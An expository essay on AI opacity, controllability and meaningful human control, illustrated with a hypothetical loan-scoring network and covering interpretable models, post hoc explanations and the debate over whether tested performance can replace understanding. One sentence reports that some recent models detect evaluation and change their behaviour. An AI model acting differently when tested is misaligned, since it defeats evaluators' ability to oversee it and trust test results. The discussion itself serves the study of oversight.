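# Model opacity and human control of AI across fields of use

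## What opacity and controllability mean

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Systems built on large neural networks are opaque even to the engineers who train them. Controllability, a separate property, is the ability of a person or other outside agent to intervene in a system's operation in time and with the intended effect. Lawmakers and standards bodies want opaque systems to be controllable. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk uses. It is an open question whether people can control these systems without understanding their internal reasoning, and how much they need to know about them in different fields.

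A hypothetical lender used to rank applicants for personal loans with a points table, which added points for years in the same job and subtracted them for missed payments. Last year it replaced the table with a neural network trained on 400,000 past loans. The network uses 200 facts about an applicant to estimate the chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 8 percent. The network identifies bad risks better than the table did, but nobody can tell how it reaches its estimates. When a woman whose application scored 11 percent asks why, neither the loan officer who signs her letter, nor the head of risk, nor the engineer who trained the network knows. This raises the question of whether the lender is in control of its lending.

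### Where opacity comes from

The engineer can see every part of the network. A modest one might pass the 200 facts to 1,000 units, pass their results to another 1,000, and combine those into one output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, replaces a negative total with zero and passes on the result. That makes about 1.2 million weights (200 × 1,000, plus 1,000 × 1,000, plus 1,000), and the engineer can print them all. Training started from random values and repeatedly adjusted every weight to make the predictions for past loans slightly more accurate. No step in that process gave a weight a meaning, so no single weight stands for "missed payments". Whatever the network has learned about missed payments is spread over thousands of weights that are also used for other facts, and what any one of them adds to a score depends on all the others. *Liability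 regimes in the age of AI* (2022) says that even people who built a system, and can see its code, parameters and data, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision. The training itself is also hard to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) names sensitivity to starting conditions as one cause, so a second run from other random values could end in quite different weights.

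Opacity has other causes, which have different remedies. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

If the lender had bought its old points table from a firm that kept the points confidential, applicants could not follow their scores, but a court could order the firm to disclose the points. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, puts COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, in this class because a trade secret hides it and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Lack of skill can also be fixed, since the lender can hire a statistician or teach the loan officer.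 But even if the lender published all 1.2 million weights and the loan officer had a doctorate in machine learning, she still could not follow how the model reached 11 percent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the same point about experts: some people could in principle understand how such a machine works but in practice cannot, because it has too many connections for a human to go through.

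So only the opacity that comes from scale and complexity remains after both disclosure and training. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, however, argues that systems built to explain themselves could reduce this mismatch as well as the illiteracy. That depends on whether the explanation describes what the network did or only gives a plausible account of it.

Whether a model is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them. Different elements are relevant to the applicant, the head of risk and a regulator, so the same network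 can be transparent enough for one of them but not for another. Greif also reports a distinction between how a model operates and what it represents. The engineer knows the arithmetic perfectly but may not know that some pattern in it represents "recently divorced".

Rost adds that some recent general-purpose models detect when they are under evaluation and change their behaviour, a kind of opacity that full access to weights and training logs does not solve. The lender does not have this problem, because a credit scorer returns the same number whether or not anyone is testing it.

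### Grades of transparency

Transparency is any information that reduces opacity. Its types can be roughly ranked by how much of the process from input to output they show.

Documentation covers what data the engineers used, how they tested the network and on whom, and which uses they advise against, but it exposes none of the network's inner workings. Logs come a step closer because they record what happened in each case: the input, the resulting score, the version of the network, and the name of anyone who overrode the score. Reasons for a single output go further, for example that two missed payments and a short time in her current job did most to raise a woman's risk score. For an opaque network, such reasons are a post hoc explanation, which a separate method works out afterwards and which may be wrong about the network.

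A readable model, usually called an interpretable model, avoids that risk. The reasons in the points table are the computation itself, and the loan officer can redo it by hand. An account of the mechanism ranks highest because it would explain what the internal parts of an otherwise unreadable model compute. Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that looks for such accounts, has so far produced partial ones.

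Meeting a higher grade does not remove the need for the lower ones. The lender cannot learn from an explanation of the network's mechanism which version scored the woman on 3 March. People may also be able to read a system's rules without understanding how they work together or seeing their effects. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed human limits even when people wrote every one of them. They also describe a rule that declines benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six consecutive months. Anyone can read it, but it may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave, which nobody would notice without considering the people it applies to.

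### Controllability and the control loop

The closest thing to an official definition of controllability comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines it as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The controller may be an authorised human or another external agent, which could be a machine.

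For control, the system must be able to represent its states to the controller, "such that the controller can control the system", and it must accept and execute instructions that move it from one state to another. Determining the system's current state is called *state observation*, and moving it to another state is a *state transition*. For the lender, the states might be "scoring and deciding", "scoring, with staff deciding" and "suspended". *Transfer of control* means that somebody else takes over the control points, which are the switches and settings used to act on the system. Handing the network's decisions to the loan officers transfers control but does not by itself correct anything.

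ISO/IEC define a state as something shown in "internal parameters or observable characteristics", so a system can be controllable through its observable behavior even if its internal workings are hidden. The specification recommends controllability for AI whose techniques cannot provide full explainability, and calls it a technical prerequisite of human oversight. But the first condition leaves open how much of the state a controller has to see, and most of the disagreement about opaque systems is about this. The definition of safety also counts uncertain states as unsafe. If the economy worsens and nobody can tell whether the scores still mean anything, the lender is in an unsafe state even if no loan has gone bad yet.

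*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people's goals. People are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. At the lender, monthly default figures and complaints provide the sensing, a risk committee decides, and the intervention is a change to the 8 percent limit or a suspension of the network. The loop also needs what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956, a range of responses wide enough to handle whatever happens in the environment. If the lender receives 3,000 applications a day and its staff can judge only 200 by hand, using a working off switch leaves 2,800 people a day without an answer. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If the committee would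 never suspend lending in the busy season, the switch adds no control during those months.

Chin and colleagues' running example, a thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20 °C, shows that a control loop can work with little understanding of what it controls. The thermostat turns the heating on below 18 and the cooling on above 22, then takes another reading. It doesn't need information about how thick the walls are, how the air moves or how many people have come in for a meeting, because their effects show up in the next reading. It does need a measured output and the correct direction of effect, which here means that heating raises the temperature. If the heating and cooling wires were swapped, the thermostat would respond to a cold room by making it colder, and would continue as the temperature fell. The heater's power and the interval between readings also matter. Chin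 and colleagues note that a thermostat that measured once a year would be hopeless.

One objection from within cybernetics is that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates, according to a 1970 theorem of Conant and Ashby that Chin and colleagues accept. The thermostat does have a model, in a sense. It consists of the single fact that heat raises temperature, which is enough for such a simple goal. Goals with more parts, or with long delays between action and effect, require a more detailed model.

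Like a thermostat, the lender can control its losses without any theory of the network. It can measure the default rate among its borrowers, and it knows that a stricter limit means fewer defaults, as long as the network still ranks risky applicants above safe ones. It could not control losses by changing a weight inside the network, because nobody knows whether that would raise or lower them. The default rate is also a less useful measurement than a temperature, because defaults take a year or more to appear and refused applicants provide no data. The lender will never learn whether the woman at 11 percent would have repaid. Feedback cannot correct errors that the lender does not observe, so it does not help people whom the network wrongly turns away.

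### Meaningful human control

A lender that controls its losses well could meet both of these definitions while treating some applicants very badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set a stricter standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took the phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it meant that humans should remain in control of lethal decisions and responsible for them, and they intended their account to cover self-driving cars and other civilian systems too. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may be pressing a button by reflex when a light goes on. A loan officer who signs 300 letters a day is acting almost as automatically.

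They set two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires that the system respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If the facts or the reasons were different, its behaviour would have to differ to match. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by responding to the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf.

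The lender's network could also rely on a misleading cue, like the snow in the earlier example. Suppose one branch had a cautious manager for twenty years, so its customers rarely defaulted and the network learned to favour its branch code. The code would stop being a reliable guide when she retired. Scoring the same applicant twice with different branch codes can reveal the problem without examining the network's internals, but someone has to think of testing the branch code. The alternative is to test every combination, and 200 facts make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. A computer can run that many comparisons, but people have to judge which differences should have changed the score, and they will not get through a million of them.

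Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track. Those reasons may be the designer's or the legislator's rather than the operator's, and a system that tracks them can still serve bad purposes.

*Tracing* requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash even though he was in no state to be responsible when it happened, because he chose to drink. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes a stronger wording from the same authors, which rules out systems "not traceable to relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person". Papers differ on what that person must understand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes it to be the system's capabilities. *Epistemic Control and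 the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes tracing to link the system's decision-making mechanism to the technical and moral understanding of the people involved. The head of risk might meet the capabilities requirement if she knows how well the network performs and where it fails. If tracing requires understanding the mechanism, probably nobody at the lender meets the requirement. The 2018 paper seems to lean towards capabilities, since it raises concerns about operators who cannot "appreciate the real capabilities of the system", but it does not settle the matter.

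### Five tasks

To control the network, the lender must do at least five things: approve it, predict what it will do, notice when it goes wrong, intervene, and account for the result. These tasks require different knowledge, and much of the confusion about control comes from treating them as one.

To approve the network, the head of risk needs three things, and its weights would not help her much with any of them. The first is the network's error rates on loans that the engineers kept out of training, with separate figures for different kinds of applicant. The second is a stated operating domain, which is the set of conditions under which her approval holds, such as loans under €20,000 to people with two years of credit history. The third is a reason to believe that next year's applicants will resemble those in the test.

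Anyone can find out what score the network gives an applicant by running it. It is harder to predict how it will score people unlike those in the records. If a factory closes and 5,000 workers with spotless histories lose their jobs in the same week, the head of risk could work out from the points table what would happen to their scores. With the network, she has to make up such applicants and feed them in, and she will only test the ones she thinks of. Knowing how the network works would probably help most in cases like this.

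To notice a fault, people need a way to judge what the right output would have been, and they need the evidence early enough to act on it. Default figures provide this evidence for approved loans, but they arrive late. Refused applicants produce no default figures, so the lender has to rely on a second opinion, such as that of a loan officer who thinks a score of 11 percent looks odd for someone with a steady salary. She has to form her own view and be confident enough in it to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. An explanation of the applicant's score might help her if it is accurate.

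Intervention requires the least insight into the network. The lender needs a control point, someone with the authority to use it, enough time, knowledge of which way the intervention will change the outcome, and a fallback, which here is the old points table. Stopping the network requires no insight into how it works. Repairing it does, because if the engineers delete the branch code from the inputs, the network may recover the same information from the postcode.

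Accounting for the result covers two duties, which Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish in their work on public bodies. The first is accountability, which means that an identifiable person answers for the decision. Documentation and logs can meet this duty by recording who approved which version and on what evidence. The second is to give the people affected reasons that they can contest. The woman wants to know what counted against her and whether it was correct, which she cannot learn from the network's accuracy over 400,000 other loans. She needs the real reasons for her own score.

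People disagree about how many of these tasks can be done while the model stays opaque. Some hold that high-stakes decisions need models people can understand, so the lender should go back to a points table or build a better one. Others hold that tested performance can substitute for understanding, and would let the network run as long as good evidence shows that it works on the people it scores. Another approach is to leave the opaque part alone and add a simple, checked monitor that overrides it whenever it nears a fixed limit. Still others would vary the transparency they require by system, asking for more as the possible harm grows more severe and harder to reverse, and as the system handles more kinds of tasks, settings and people.

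## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

Supporters of readable models often start from a hospital study described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about each patient. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks on real patients, because a less accurate model made of plain rules included a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma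 are less likely to die.

The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that asthmatics probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and get help earlier. An insurer could use the pattern to estimate future costs, but a hospital could not use it to decide whom to send home, because asthmatics survived thanks to care they might not get if the hospital followed the model. Testing the network on patients kept out of training would not have exposed the problem, since the asthmatics among them had gone to intensive care too.

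The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They withheld the network because they could not tell what other faults it had. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The project therefore used logistic regression, which had the same asthma fault, but anyone could find the weight that caused it and change it.

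### Correcting one term

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and fitted a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability into log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how many points each value of a single fact, such as age, adds or subtracts. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 maps. A total score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

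Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which is a risk of about 10 percent, and the asthma term subtracts 0.3. An otherwise average asthmatic then scores −2.5, or 7.6 percent. A doctor who sees this can set the term to zero, which returns the patient's risk to 10 percent, or redraw it at +0.3, which raises the risk to 13 percent. Neither edit changes any other curve. The model's builders also centre every term on zero across the training patients, so removing one does not push everybody's risk up or down. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on a tool for such edits, sets the term to zero and calls this conservative, because asthmatics should arguably be given a higher risk than average. How much higher is a matter of judgement, since the records contain few asthmatics whom the hospitals left untreated. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead suggests adding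 a missing fact closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the risk.

Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. Wheezing, another of the 46 facts, could carry some of the same pattern, just as the lender's network could recover a deleted branch code from the postcode.

In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. The rules of the 1990s had not included these patterns. This is good evidence for readable models, because it shows people finding faults that they had not thought to test for. But Caruana and his co-authors picked out these curves because a lower risk is surprising in such patients, and they would probably have missed a false pattern that looked plausible. Large models are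 also hard to check in full. When Caruana and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 facts per patient and more than 4,000 terms, they did not try to examine the whole model, but looked at the six largest terms for each of three patients.

### Explanations added afterwards

The lender might reply that it can keep its network and use a separate method to produce the reasons. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She mainly criticizes post hoc explanations. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods for producing them.

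LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains one output at a time. For the woman who scored 11 percent, it would generate several thousand fictional applicants by changing a few facts about her, then run them through the network. It would fit a simple weighted sum to the network's scores, counting the applicants most like her more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe a straight-line approximation to the network near this applicant, and they can change depending on how "near" is defined.

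SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a score among the facts using a rule from game theory. Suppose the average applicant scores 5 percent, and only two facts set the woman apart: missed payments and a short time in her job. She would score 7 percent with the missed payments alone, 5 percent with the short time in her job alone, and 11 percent with both. If SHAP adds the payments first, they contribute 2 points and the job then contributes 4. If it adds the job first, the job contributes nothing and the payments then contribute 6. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the payments get 4 points and the job gets 2, which together make up the difference between 5 and 11. With 200 facts there are too many combinations to try, so the general version uses a sample of them.

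If the woman had been in her job longer, she would have scored 7 percent, below the limit of 8, and got the loan. A loan officer who reads "short time in job: 2 points" may conclude that she would have scored 9 percent, still above the limit. The arithmetic of SHAP is correct here, but the 2 points are an average over the different orders in which facts can be added to the model, which is not the same as the effect of changing one fact.

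Rudin's argument is more general than that. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that is meant to reproduce what the first one does. If it did so perfectly, it would equal the original, and the lender could discard the network and use the explanation instead. Otherwise, it is wrong about the network for some applicants. If an explanation agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and the loan officer cannot tell whether a given applicant is one of them.

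Even full agreement on the outputs would not be enough, because a simple model can reach the same answers by a different route. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a tool that used only those two could have produced the same result. Rudin prefers to call simple models fitted to another model's outputs "summaries of predictions". She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected the output. In her example, the maps of the evidence for a husky and for a flute in the same photograph look almost identical.

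Her claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a simple model that stands in for the whole network, but not for every statement about the network. For example, "With an average time in your job you would have scored 7 percent" is exactly true, and the lender can check it by changing one input and running the network again. Rudin finds such counterfactual statements insufficient for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a refusal may differ from person to person, and the statement does not help anyone who has to weigh facts not in the database. A judge, for instance, must combine a COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime, which the score leaves out. The judge could see this omission if the formula were public.

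Researchers can measure how wrong the explanations are by applying them to a readable model whose true workings are known. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, did this with an explainable boosting machine, or EBM, a current version of the additive model above. They ranked the facts by their real importance in the model and compared that ranking with the ones from LIME and SHAP, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The general version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and its ten most important facts included only about six of the real ten. These rankings cover the model as a whole, so they do not show how often the reasons in a single refusal letter would be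 wrong. Still, an additive model is an easy case, and it seems unlikely that LIME would do better on the lender's network.

### Does control require a model of the thing controlled?

Some supporters of this view argue that control itself requires understanding. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) warns that giving people control over an AI model may be dangerous if they don't properly understand how it works. Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates seems to give this warning mathematical support.

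In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it keeps the outcomes as uniform as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the entropy of the outcomes, which grows as they become more varied. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose one of the best regulators sometimes took action A and sometimes action B in the same state, and these led to different outcomes. Always choosing the action whose outcome was already more common would make the outcomes more uniform, so the regulator could not have been one of the best. A and B must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can drop one and become simpler.

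Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model. For the thermostat in the previous section, the mapping has three lines: heat when the room is too cold, cool when it is too warm, and otherwise do nothing. The theorem does not require any particular method of finding the mapping, so trial and error would do. It also describes the best and simplest regulator, while a lender may be content with one that is good enough.

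Defaults on the lender's loans might rise because of a recession or because the network is relying on an outdated branch code. A stricter limit for everyone is the right response to a recession but the wrong response to a bad code. If the risk committee sees only the default rate, it cannot tell which problem it has or choose the right response. Information that separates the two could come from inside the network, but unemployment figures or a breakdown of defaults by branch would also work. The theorem therefore supports a demand that operators be able to observe every difference that calls for a different action, but it does not establish that they must understand the mechanism.

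Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, a chapter on meaningful human control, make the stronger claim that a lack of transparency "directly creates a control vacuum". Their example is a recruitment tool that Amazon halted in 2018 because it discriminated against women. In their account, inadequate disclosure of the training data and of how the tool selected features kept people from spotting the bias quickly. But people at Amazon did spot it and stop the tool, so the case is evidence that opacity delays control, which can do serious harm in the meantime, and not that it removes control. Liu and Xu also count data sources and logs as transparency, and the lender can supply both without a readable model. They come closest to Rudin when they advise designers to prefer easily explained models when these meet the performance requirements.

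### Rule lists and the search for simple models

Rudin's case depends heavily on how often readable models meet those requirements, which is a factual question. If a readable model approved fewer good borrowers or missed more dying patients than an opaque one, using it would harm people. She calls it a myth that a trade-off between accuracy and readability is unavoidable. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or debt.

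One reason people believe in the trade-off, she thinks, is that older methods for building simple models were poor. They added rules one at a time and then pruned some away, and could end up with 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate. CORELS, an algorithm for building rule lists that Rudin helped to develop, instead looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

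The algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least the penalty λ, which is one percentage point at λ = 0.01.

Trying every possible list would take too long even on a small dataset, so CORELS uses proofs to rule out most lists without checking them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 percent of cases, for a total of 0.36. CORELS then builds the first two rules of another list. If those two rules already misclassify 35 percent of all cases in the data, the total is at least 0.37, and adding rules cannot lower it. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules. Once every list has been checked or ruled out, the best one found is certain to have the lowest total. This guarantee covers only lists built from the conditions the analysts supplied, and it applies only to the training data.

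CORELS produced its list in under a minute from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list's rates of correct and false predictions are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries on COMPAS forms, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

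The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence on whether complex models predict better than readable ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin says that people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison mainly shows that the courts gained no accuracy from secrecy. Better evidence comes from two studies she cites, in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

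In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with an additive model that needed no explanation. She reports that opaque and readable models performed equally well on FICO's data. She also recalls a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then correcting them.

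### The argument from many good models

Rudin offers a theoretical reason why simple and accurate models might be common. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions for particular people. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a model that people can read. Very different methods often reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data, which she takes as a sign that these sets are large.

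This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists, and Rudin words it cautiously ("probably", "often"). It is also uncomfortable for the lender, because if many models are equally good overall but disagree about individuals, the woman who scored 11 percent might have scored 6 on another. A readable replacement would let her see the reasons for her score, but it would still be only one of the many equally good models the lender could have chosen.

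### Recent comparisons

On the pneumonia records, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, ahead of two opaque methods at 0.846 and 0.849. On hospital readmissions, it scored 0.7833, against 0.7835 for the best opaque method. Those results are from 2015, and opaque models have improved since. The newest opaque models for tables are tabular foundation models, large networks that their developers train in advance on many other tables. The user gives the model past cases along with the new one, and it makes a prediction for the new case without any training on the task.

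Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared two foundation models from 2025 with eight other methods at identifying people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which people can read, reached an AUC of 0.8430, the better foundation model reached 0.8440, and all ten methods were within 0.0045 of each other. Removing two columns that mostly record what doctors do after finding heart disease lowered every method's AUC by about 0.05, so the choice of data mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the better foundation model took 19 minutes.

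The same study tested the claim that readable models are easier to repair. With one cut-off for everybody, the EBM identified 89 percent of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75 percent of the women. Zeroing every term that involved sex left a gap of about 4 points, because other variables also contributed to the difference. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. But using separate cut-offs for men and women had the same effect with an opaque model. The EBM's advantage was a record of exactly what the analysts had changed.

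Broader comparisons are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that uses Elo, the chess rating system, to rank prediction methods across 51 tables. The best version of the EBM scored 1292, and the leading method, a neural network, scored 1569. That gap means the leader would win about 83 percent of pairings between the two. For anyone choosing a model, the size of the errors matters more than the number of wins. Switching from the EBM to the best method for each table would have reduced error by an average of 14.4 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for switching from the leader.

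Opaque models have since moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own foundation model, ranks the model's strongest version first on the same 51 tables. *TabAbax* (2026) lists 99 methods on those tables, with other foundation models at the top. Elo ratings from different years are not comparable, because the opponents change. But an unchanged method's distance from the best method on each table can only grow as better methods are added, so the EBM's distance is probably more than 14.4 percent by now. *TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for running foundation models, estimates that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, a strong older kind of opaque model. If the lender gained as much, it would get 60 to 120 more of its 3,000 daily applications right.

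Readable methods are improving as well. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. The EBM was the strongest overall, though the others were often close on yes-or-no predictions. The study did not include opaque models, so it helps in choosing among readable models but does not show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using one. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that matched boosted trees on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions a hybrid, GAMformer, in which a foundation model produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

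These results suggest that readable models on tabular data are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones, and sometimes equally accurate, but that they are less accurate on average and the gap has probably grown since Rudin wrote. Nobody can tell in advance how much accuracy a readable model will lose on a given table. That makes her policy proposals easier to defend than her general claim. The stricter proposal would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Under the milder rule, the lender would have to train an EBM on its 400,000 loans and publish the difference in accuracy, so the debate could focus on a measured gap.

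### Images and language

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model. That position is hard to defend for data that isn't in tables. An additive model needs inputs that are each meaningful on their own, and the brightness of a single pixel doesn't indicate whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Rudin accepts that short rules over pixels make no sense, and that computer vision has no clear definition of a readable model.

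Her answer is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with stored examples of each, then adds up the similarities to choose a label. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The explanation is part of the computation, but only the last part. An opaque network still works out how similar two throats are, and a user who sees that they match cannot tell whether the reason was colour, texture or lighting.

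Readable models could matter a good deal in medicine. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which showed what kind of machine had taken them. She says a readable model would have exposed this, and concedes that "even an explainable model", the kind she criticises, would have done so.

Language tasks are even harder for readable models. No rule list or set of curves can summarise a case file or answer a customer's letter, so general-purpose language models have no readable alternative. Even Rudin's stricter rule would allow them, since it applies only where an equally good readable model exists. Researchers are instead trying to understand how these networks work internally, so far with partial results. In the meantime, a lender could use a language model to extract income and debts from bank statements, then enter the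 figures in a points table. The woman could then check every point in her score, but if the language model had misread her salary, the table would not show why it had made the mistake.

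## The view that tested performance can replace understanding

Defenders of opaque models reply to Rudin that people rely on many things they cannot explain because tests have shown that those things work. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019, and several critics have since answered him. Supporters of driverless cars make a similar argument from crash records.

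London first considers why people expect explanations. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because she knows the loads and the strength of the materials and can calculate the stresses. Her theory of what makes bridges fall is nearly complete, so a sound explanation is good evidence of a safe bridge. Medicine has few theories of that quality. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for more than fifty years because it helps stabilise patients' moods, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

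Medical theories are also often wrong. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Another theory led doctors to treat late-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, a treatment that also harmed patients without benefiting them. In a trial of beta-carotene and retinol for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements got more cancer and died more often than those who did not. About half of drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, although researchers had reasons to expect them to work.

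London concludes that in medicine a careful test is better evidence than a good explanation. If a hospital chose a less accurate model because people could understand it, the hospital would miss some patients' diseases and give other patients needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for such models "a lethal prejudice" if they don't bring benefits that make up for this harm.

He sets a demanding standard for testing. Developers should validate a model for one specific task, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, and look for the circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. A high score on old records would not be enough, so they should then compare the model with current practice in a trial that measures patients' health. Hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

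London applies this to the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study. He says the prediction was correct for patients under usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care. He adds that readable models carry their own risk, because a doctor who sees a plausible pattern may mistake it for a cause and act on it.

London is right that the doctors could have seen the problem by thinking about where the data came from, but a readable rule made them think of asthma. A trial of the kind he recommends might also have missed the fault. Suppose 5 percent of pneumonia patients have asthma, and a model sends too many of them home but improves decisions about everyone else. Total deaths could fall while deaths among asthmatics rose, and the researchers would notice the rise only if they counted asthmatics separately.

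### Human opacity and reliable processes

Also in 2019, John Zerilli and co-authors argued that critics of opaque AI hold it to a double standard. A judge cannot report what her neurons did, and she may have come up with the reasons she gives after making up her mind. London makes a similar point about doctors, who constantly judge whether a trial's results apply to a patient older or sicker than its participants, and often cannot say how they reached their view.

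Courts expect a judge to state reasons that a higher court can examine, not to explain how her brain works. Zerilli and his co-authors want the same kind of justification from machines. The lender's network produces a score of 11 percent without reasons, so it falls short even of the standard applied to people. A fault in the network also affects all 3,000 applicants a day, while a loan officer's prejudices affect only the applicants she sees. However, the lender can repeat the branch-code test on the network as often as it likes, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application and get tired.

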